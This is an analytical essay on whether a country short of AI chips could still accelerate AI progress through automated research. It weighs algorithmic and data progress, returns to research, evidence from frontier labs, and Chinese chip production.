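No evidence points to a ceiling this hard. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a tenfold compute gap between two developers of Transformers is equivalent to a 24-fold gap in LSTM compute. That is between the tenfold gap in the usual model and the hundredfold gap in the extreme one. The larger numbers are partly due to the units used, since in all three cases the smaller country would catch up if it had ten times the training compute. The more serious problem for the smaller country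 is that it can no longer catch up through better algorithms alone.

### Searching for methods that suit small runs

These findings come from a period when the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Researchers had much more reason to look for methods that would help in the next, larger run than to perfect small ones. Sanderson and colleagues expect research to turn towards methods that work at any size if hardware stops growing. A country stuck with small runs would presumably do the same, and automated researchers would let it try far more ideas. The slow progress measured at small scale might then mainly reflect researchers' focus on larger runs.

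Epoch AI accepts that such methods could exist but thinks they are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more of them by now. This objection is somewhat persuasive, since university researchers have always worked with small budgets and had a strong incentive to make small models much better. But the results of a few thousand academics are weak evidence of what 100,000 automated researchers might find.

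There is some evidence of respectable progress at small scale. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering optimisations. Excluding hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, or about 1.9-fold a year, at a scale that almost any university could afford.

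Not all of this could continue. Engineering optimisations have limits, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have probably improved training less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of what made nanochat cheap came from a field whose leading developers were constantly scaling up their training runs.

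A country with small runs might also miss good ideas because they perform badly in its tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that worked in small runs and failed in big ones. Josephson thinks leading laboratories avoid these mistakes by running experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is small by their standards. Even the country with 22,000 chips could run dozens of such experiments at once, so it could probably recognise many of the methods that work at scale, but it couldn't use them in a large enough run.

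Forethought describes possible improvements as lying in separate pools, each of which opens when training runs reach a certain size. On this view, past progress is a poor guide to what happens when compute stops growing, and algorithms could improve faster or slower than it suggests. A leader that stopped at a very large scale might find a pool full of methods that nobody had been able to test before, while a country stuck at a size the leaders passed years ago would be searching a pool that many others had already explored.

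### Better data

A country short of training compute could also improve its training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam questions. Developers spend heavily on data. Millidge estimates that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

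Millidge admitted that he had little detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran much the same test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

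The combined gain was smaller than those figures suggest. Patel and Han report a 1.57-fold gain a year when both change together, which comes to 15-fold over six years, while multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give 44-fold. The improvements overlap, as they did in the ablation experiments.

This doesn't contradict the finding that two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gains in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text and ran no experiments on data, whereas Patel and Han tested abilities that better data can target directly. But if developers collect training material that resembles the tests, some of the measured progress reflects preparation for those tests and may do little to help a model conduct original research.

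Improving training data is an attractive option for a country with few chips. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Similarly, Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Automated researchers are also well suited to this work, since they can train small models on different selections of text and see which does best. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

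But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. Further gains would require new data, from human experts or from other models. Hiring experts takes money more than chips, which may suit a rich country under export controls. Generating data with models takes inference compute, and if the data comes from a stronger foreign model, part of the apparent efficiency gain depends on the compute someone else used to train that model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

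### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues make the most explicit forecast of AI progress when compute grows more slowly. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that it can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

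In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

All the growth rates are logarithmic, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long. At a doubling every seven months, that equals about ten and a half months of progress. This is close to the 10 to 12 months that a tenfold compute gap implied in the comparison of American and Chinese models.

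In the second step, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that matters for improving algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to experiment compute, so everything on the right-hand side rises and falls with the supply of chips. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven. If compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

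They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, with similar slopes in both families, though the rise levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This supports the first step but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. That is hard to settle from historical data, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew together.

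Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about the usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and even week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

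These delays come from a main model in which neither human nor AI labour affects algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In another version, human researchers do contribute, and their numbers keep growing at the past rate. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because it reflects an OpenAI workforce growing 1.6-fold a year. An automated workforce could grow much faster, and the forecast would then be too pessimistic unless limits on experiments or on the size of training runs held progress back.

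## How strong the returns to automated research are

An automated workforce can grow much faster than a human one, but that helps a country only if more research keeps producing worthwhile improvements in software. The returns to research effort, r, measure this. The best data that Eth and Davidson found put r at 1.4, but the range extends below 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. Newer estimates haven't settled whether r is above 1, but they show more clearly what the answer depends on.

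### Returns before automation

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for Epoch AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of papers in a field, which they used as a measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Language models had the highest value, 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21), according to Tadepalli. The value for computer vision was 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09).

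Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. The timing depends heavily on r. In the growth model, if software starts by tripling every year and researchers never duplicate each other's work, a tenfold speed-up takes 1.7 years when r is 1.9 and nearly five years when r is 1.2.

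The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort. A count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models, such as residual connections, which the Transformer uses and which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

For a country short of chips, the bigger problem is that these estimates, like Eth and Davidson's, credit researchers with progress that partly came from growing compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold) and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.1 (threefold). Compute gets a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending:

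r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Even this value applies only while compute grows along with labour. If the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort can grow, so r falls by two-thirds. The estimates from papers drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate drops to about 0.3. These figures assume that labour can replace experiments fairly easily (a σ of 1), and a lower σ would reduce r further.

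Software would still improve, but more slowly each year. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would then take just under seven years if r was 1.5 before the reduction, and about seventeen and a half years if it was 0.96. Forethought also reduces r for fixed compute but ends at 1.2, because it first nearly triples the starting value to allow for more capable models and improvements after training. Whether the result is an explosion or a long slowdown depends largely on those two gains, which nobody has measured well.

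Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more informative than further statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much a compute shortage reduces innovation, and testing whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones. They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, which is roughly what Patel and Han later tested. A proper test at the frontier would need a frontier training run, which few organisations could do.

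### What automated researchers do now

Evidence from inside the leading laboratories is more direct, although the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index in which the share of the company's research led by AI rose to 26%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

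Even if AI led 26% of the work and people could spend all their time on the other 74%, the same staff would get through only about 35% more work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the volume of AI labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. Yet people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Each researcher also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot.

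OpenAI's researchers seem able to use more chips than they have. In August, security restrictions limited work on the company's Astra models, and the compute used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers soon increased their use of other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

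In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Even with an accurate figure, it would be hard to estimate how much faster AI progress would become. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a power of the productivity gain, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

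METR later spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and made an estimate between those two. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those numbers, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This fits Anthropic's view in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had sped up its research significantly but less than twofold.

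The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This is less encouraging for a country whose chip supply has stopped growing, because the acceleration might still have depended on some growth in training compute, even though METR is confident that faster growth didn't cause it.

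In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which could be very important to a laboratory without speeding up its progress beyond the earlier trend.

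### Judgement, and the height of the apples

AI is weakest at choosing which problems to work on, but it is getting better at choosing the next step in a project. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that was shown how each session ended then rated the model's suggestion against the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had done badly, the trend is more informative than the percentages. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, though in both tests people had already chosen the problem.

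When the goal is fixed and a program can score the result, AI already far outperforms people. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), Tom Cunningham, Manish Shetty and colleagues found that agents' gains on NanoGPT, a small language model, flattened once spending reached a few thousand dollars a run. Cunningham and Shetty have proposed an explanation that compares research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. Adding more agents gets the apples within reach picked sooner, but picking the higher ones requires a better model.

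*An apple picking model for AI R&D* applies this to the experiments that Ho and Whitfill want. Anyone who runs them in the next year or two will probably be studying AI that can't do the whole job, and will find diminishing returns for that reason alone. The results wouldn't show what happens once AI can do the whole job. For the same reason, the NanoGPT result is good evidence about the effect of adding more of today's agents, but not about full automation. The argument is also discouraging for a country with weaker models than the leader, because its agents can find fewer improvements, and the leader may already have found and published many of them.

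### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself now, before full automation. In their model, better software affects further progress in two ways. It makes the next improvement harder to find, and it makes AI more capable, which adds research effort. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software raises the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1%. In the notation of the growth model, this requires

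(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

The first term is the direct effect of better software. In the second, c is the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software efficiency rises by one unit on a natural logarithmic scale (2.7-fold), and e is the proportional increase in research effort from each point. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × e × c > 1

In the earlier model of full automation, doubling the software's efficiency doubled the workforce, so e × c equalled 1 and only r mattered. When people still do much of the work, e × c can be less than 1.

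Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores. The loop therefore sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

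For the actual increase, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well below the 15% needed to meet the condition. Meeting it over those 16 points would have required research effort to rise more than ninefold.

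The 9% is probably too high as an average, both because of the doubts about the survey and because it is based on the assumption that research effort rises as much as staff productivity. Research also needs experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, which is roughly the share of salaries in the cost of developing a model, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That works out to 3% per point, not 9%.

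But the return may have risen rapidly, which an average would not show. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to each point has been increasing, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19%. The threshold is uncertain too. With r at 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the survey figure would already be high enough for the loop to sustain itself. The calculation therefore suggests that today's loop is probably too weak, but the margin is too small to rely on for long.

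Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate e without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to giving AI researchers 15–30% more inference compute. How much this increases research effort depends on the share of the research budget used to run them. To reach a 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half if the gain is equivalent to 30% more compute, and the entire budget if it is equivalent to 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but AI 2027 forecast that a leading company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers. If that forecast is roughly right, the loop is much further from sustaining itself than the survey suggests.

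### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli examines whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires AI to improve fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Each condition compares one kind of improvement with the growth of research inputs:

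efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

capability returns = rate at which human-only work shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research inputs]

Both must be above 1. Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research inputs, measured as staffing at the leading laboratories, grew 2.4-fold, or 0.86. The efficiency returns are the ratio of the two logarithmic rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

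Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. To estimate how much more of the work AI can do as its horizon grows, Tadepalli examines how long people took to complete 96 of METR's tasks. Judging by the longest tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

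Both central estimates pass the test, but both intervals include values that fail it. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Progress eventually accelerated in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

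Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's rate is a weighted average of four estimates that measure different things. The table shows what each estimate would imply by itself.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models, excluding hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
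| Compute for training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it measures how efficiently models run once trained, which determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. But developers can get some of this efficiency by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which a country with few chips may not have. The last row is the most worrying for a country whose training runs have stopped growing. If it could use only the improvements that help at every scale, and found them no faster than in the past, it would be far from a self-sustaining loop.

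### Why the two answers differ

The papers' estimates of historical returns are almost the same, at 1 and 1.07. Their estimates of how much research effort better AI adds differ, mainly because they cover different periods. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1% gain in software efficiency has recently added about 0.6% to research effort, because people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's result applies to a later stage, when AI does almost all of the work and a 1% gain adds about 1%. The loop could therefore be too weak today but come close to the threshold as automation spreads.

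Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of experiment compute and training compute, the two that matter most to a compute-limited country. Counting experiment compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, raises the estimated growth of inputs to 1.15 and lowers the estimated efficiency returns to 0.8. This corrects the historical measurement but doesn't show what would happen if the supply of experiments stopped growing.

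The capability estimate also depends on extrapolation. Important research projects last for months, but only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. On the other hand, the model assigns little value to AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, because it represents such an advance only as greater efficiency on a task that AI can already do.

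### Weaker models and fewer chips

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on how many chips a country has. Chips and models do affect how much research the country can do in the meantime, and Tadepalli's formula for research output allows us to compare them:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour, and L is the number of human researchers. Suppose the leader's AI can do 90% of research tasks and has the labour of 100 researchers for every human one. A follower with the same number of people and a tenth of the chips has ten. If its models are also behind, they can do fewer of the tasks. At the pace Tadepalli estimates, AI that is four months behind can do 77% of them, and AI that is eight months behind can do 46%. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the people could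 achieve without AI.

| AI labour per human researcher | No lag | Four months behind | Eight months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 26 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

A tenfold shortage of chips reduces output from 68 to 11 when the models are good. With models eight months behind, the shortage has little effect, because most of the AI researchers are idle until people finish the tasks that AI can't do. A country with few chips therefore loses little from a four-month lag but about two thirds of its output from an eight-month one. Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier include both four and eight months.

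These multiples depend on the 90% starting point and on Tadepalli's assumptions, and they don't account for any shortage of experiments. Even so, a country with weak models should probably close the capability gap before it runs more copies. The multiples also show how much a follower could lose if the leader stopped sharing its best models. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a follower with equally good models but a tenth of the leader's chips is in the same position as if it had equal chips and were two and a half years behind in efficiency.

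### Gains that stay where results are easy to check

Most of the evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to well-defined tasks, and so do the time horizons on which Tadepalli's capability returns are based. METR rates those tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work. The average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8.

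Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability that makes it useful elsewhere. Only the narrow kind has to improve for AI's self-improvement to sustain itself. A country could then see very rapid progress in programming, mathematics and the efficiency of its models, but much slower progress in work where mistakes take months to appear. By some definitions this would count as an intelligence explosion, but it might do little for the country's hospitals and factories.

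Progress could be uneven within AI research too. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed for training falls from 100 units to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain, and further work on the same process achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. This is awkward for a country with few chips, because many of the improvements it can test most easily can produce only limited gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

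In one Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents scored much higher than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap each group closed between a model with a weak supervisor and one trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

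Anthropic nevertheless thinks that automating easily checked work may be enough to keep AI advancing quickly. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI might also acquire judgement, as it has acquired other skills it once lacked. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn, which would quickly broaden the gains.

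If that doesn't happen, developers will need evidence from outside the laboratory about how well their AI performs tasks that no program can score. Much of this evidence comes from customers. A country that moved its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers would get less of it, and might not notice that its models were improving only on its own tests.

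## Whether a country can build its way out of the shortage

Most of the calculations so far hold a country's stock of chips fixed and estimate how far better software can take it. But a government that can't buy enough chips can try to make more, and AI could help with that. Forethought describes two hardware loops that could run alongside the software loop. In one, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, so that the same number of factories makes better chips. In the other, AI and robots expand production itself, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. In both, the extra compute produces more capable AI, which is then used to improve the chips or expand production further.

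### Why the hardware loops are slower

A software improvement can reach the automated researchers after a training run of about three months, or sooner if it needs no retraining. A better chip design takes many months to get into a factory and be produced in large enough numbers to matter. Building a new factory takes years. If it takes three years and each generation of factories doubles output, production grows by only 26% a year. For production to grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI compute has since 2022, each generation would have to produce 36 times as much as the last.

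Forethought also expects AI to automate hardware work later than software work. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so developers have little of it to train AI on. Testing hardware ideas requires physical experiments. Building factories without people would take advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

Once running, though, the hardware loops may be stronger. Each doubling of hardware research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, whereas most estimates for software are between one and two. Production doesn't face the same diminishing returns, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, at least until raw materials run short. Forethought puts the chance that a fully automated loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology,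 80% for chip production, and 90% with all three running. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, which is a large omission for a country under export controls.

Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a millionfold, though only a hundredfold within the current paradigm. It also thinks chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

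If acceleration required better software and chips but no new factories, Forethought expects it would mostly involve the United States and its partners in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China's factories would matter more if production had to expand too. In one scenario of this kind, AI progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and then speeds up, which would give an industrial country some time to catch up.

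### How weak loops add up

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still contribute to it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth accelerates if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

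A simplified version for AI shows how this works. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how many dollars go into chips. Let s, h and m be the percentages by which these three rise when AI labour grows by 1%. AI labour then sustains its own acceleration if

s + h + m > 1

Suppose s is 0.5. If AI can do a tenth of hardware research, and each doubling of that research brings five doublings of computing power per dollar, h is also 0.5. If m is 0.2, the total is 1.2, although no single loop reaches 1. The high returns to hardware research explain why automating a small part of it matters so much. (Forethought's five doublings count all inputs to hardware research, including equipment and experiments, so the figure for AI labour alone would be lower.)

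In an illustrative calculation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors would lead to explosive growth within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would cross the threshold for such growth, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

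These thresholds are low partly because, in the simple model, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour without limit (a σ of 1). If people remained essential for some tasks, adding AI labour would achieve less and less. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that growth might take many decades to explode in an economy just above the threshold.

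The historical returns to hardware research came from an international industry, including ASML's machines, TSMC's manufacturing and Nvidia's designs. A country cut off from foreign suppliers has to reproduce those machines itself, so it will probably get less computing power from each unit of effort at first, although it knows they can be built.

### When money can't buy chips

The third term, m, represents the feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes the AI better. Freedom Frequency reports that American laboratories can earn far more than Chinese ones and use the money to hire talented engineers, including many from China who also want access to more compute. Brookings adds that Chinese developers have far less access to capital.

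Export controls weaken this loop even for a company with plenty of money. The loop's strength, m, is the product of two numbers: the percentage rise in chip spending when AI labour grows by 1%, and the percentage rise in chips bought when spending grows by 1%. If these are 0.25 and 0.8 for the leader, m is 0.2, as in the example. If the first number is the same for a country's developers but the second is only 0.2, because sellers mostly respond to higher spending by charging more, m falls to 0.05.

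The controls can also reduce the hardware term, since a better chip design adds compute only if the country has access to a factory that can make it. If that halves h to 0.25, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.8. AI progress would accelerate in the leading country and slow down in the other one, even with the same returns to software research. These numbers are invented to illustrate how controls on hardware could determine whether progress accelerates, as well as how fast it starts.

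The November rule on renting chips abroad shows how quickly money can stop buying computing power. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that they can't ship servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Public trade statistics suggest the rule affects at least $11 billion of trade in 2026.

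American companies can't buy as many chips as they want either. CNAS (2026) says that suppliers can't expand fast enough to meet demand, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. But suppliers serve American companies first, and Chinese companies need permission to buy.

Some of the money that can't buy foreign chips goes to domestic makers. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports that revenue at Biren, a Chinese chip designer, rose nearly 2,000% in a year to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. That is about 1% of what Chinese companies had spent on Nvidia's H20 before the restrictions of April 2025. Domestic revenue may eventually pay for new factories, but this version of the money loop can't work until they open.

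### Forecasts of Chinese chip production

Forecasters have disagreed about Huawei's output for years, partly because they count different things. For 2025, Epoch AI cited a reported company target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips, while US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips. Huawei's past output is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, in Taiwan, made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export restrictions.

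RAND counts those dies as equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Yet China's total stock of legal and domestic chips at the end of 2025, including Nvidia's, was only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Many of the dies had therefore probably not been made into working chips, most likely because high-bandwidth memory was scarce.

The more pessimistic forecasts have held up well so far. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, used generous assumptions and still projected that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4%. Huawei's output can grow while this percentage falls, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

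SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about die production. It forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its relevant capacity on them, and several million with a much smaller share. Hart estimates that the Ascend 910C, which combines two dies, has 60–70% of an H100's performance when running language models. Twenty million dies would then make 10 million of these chips, equivalent to 6 to 7 million H100s, or over three times China's stock at the end of 2025.

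That many dies would be useless without memory. Up to three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. As the stockpile runs out, Chinese memory makers will have to increase output several-fold just to keep Huawei's production from falling. Some forecasters expect large increases in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands.

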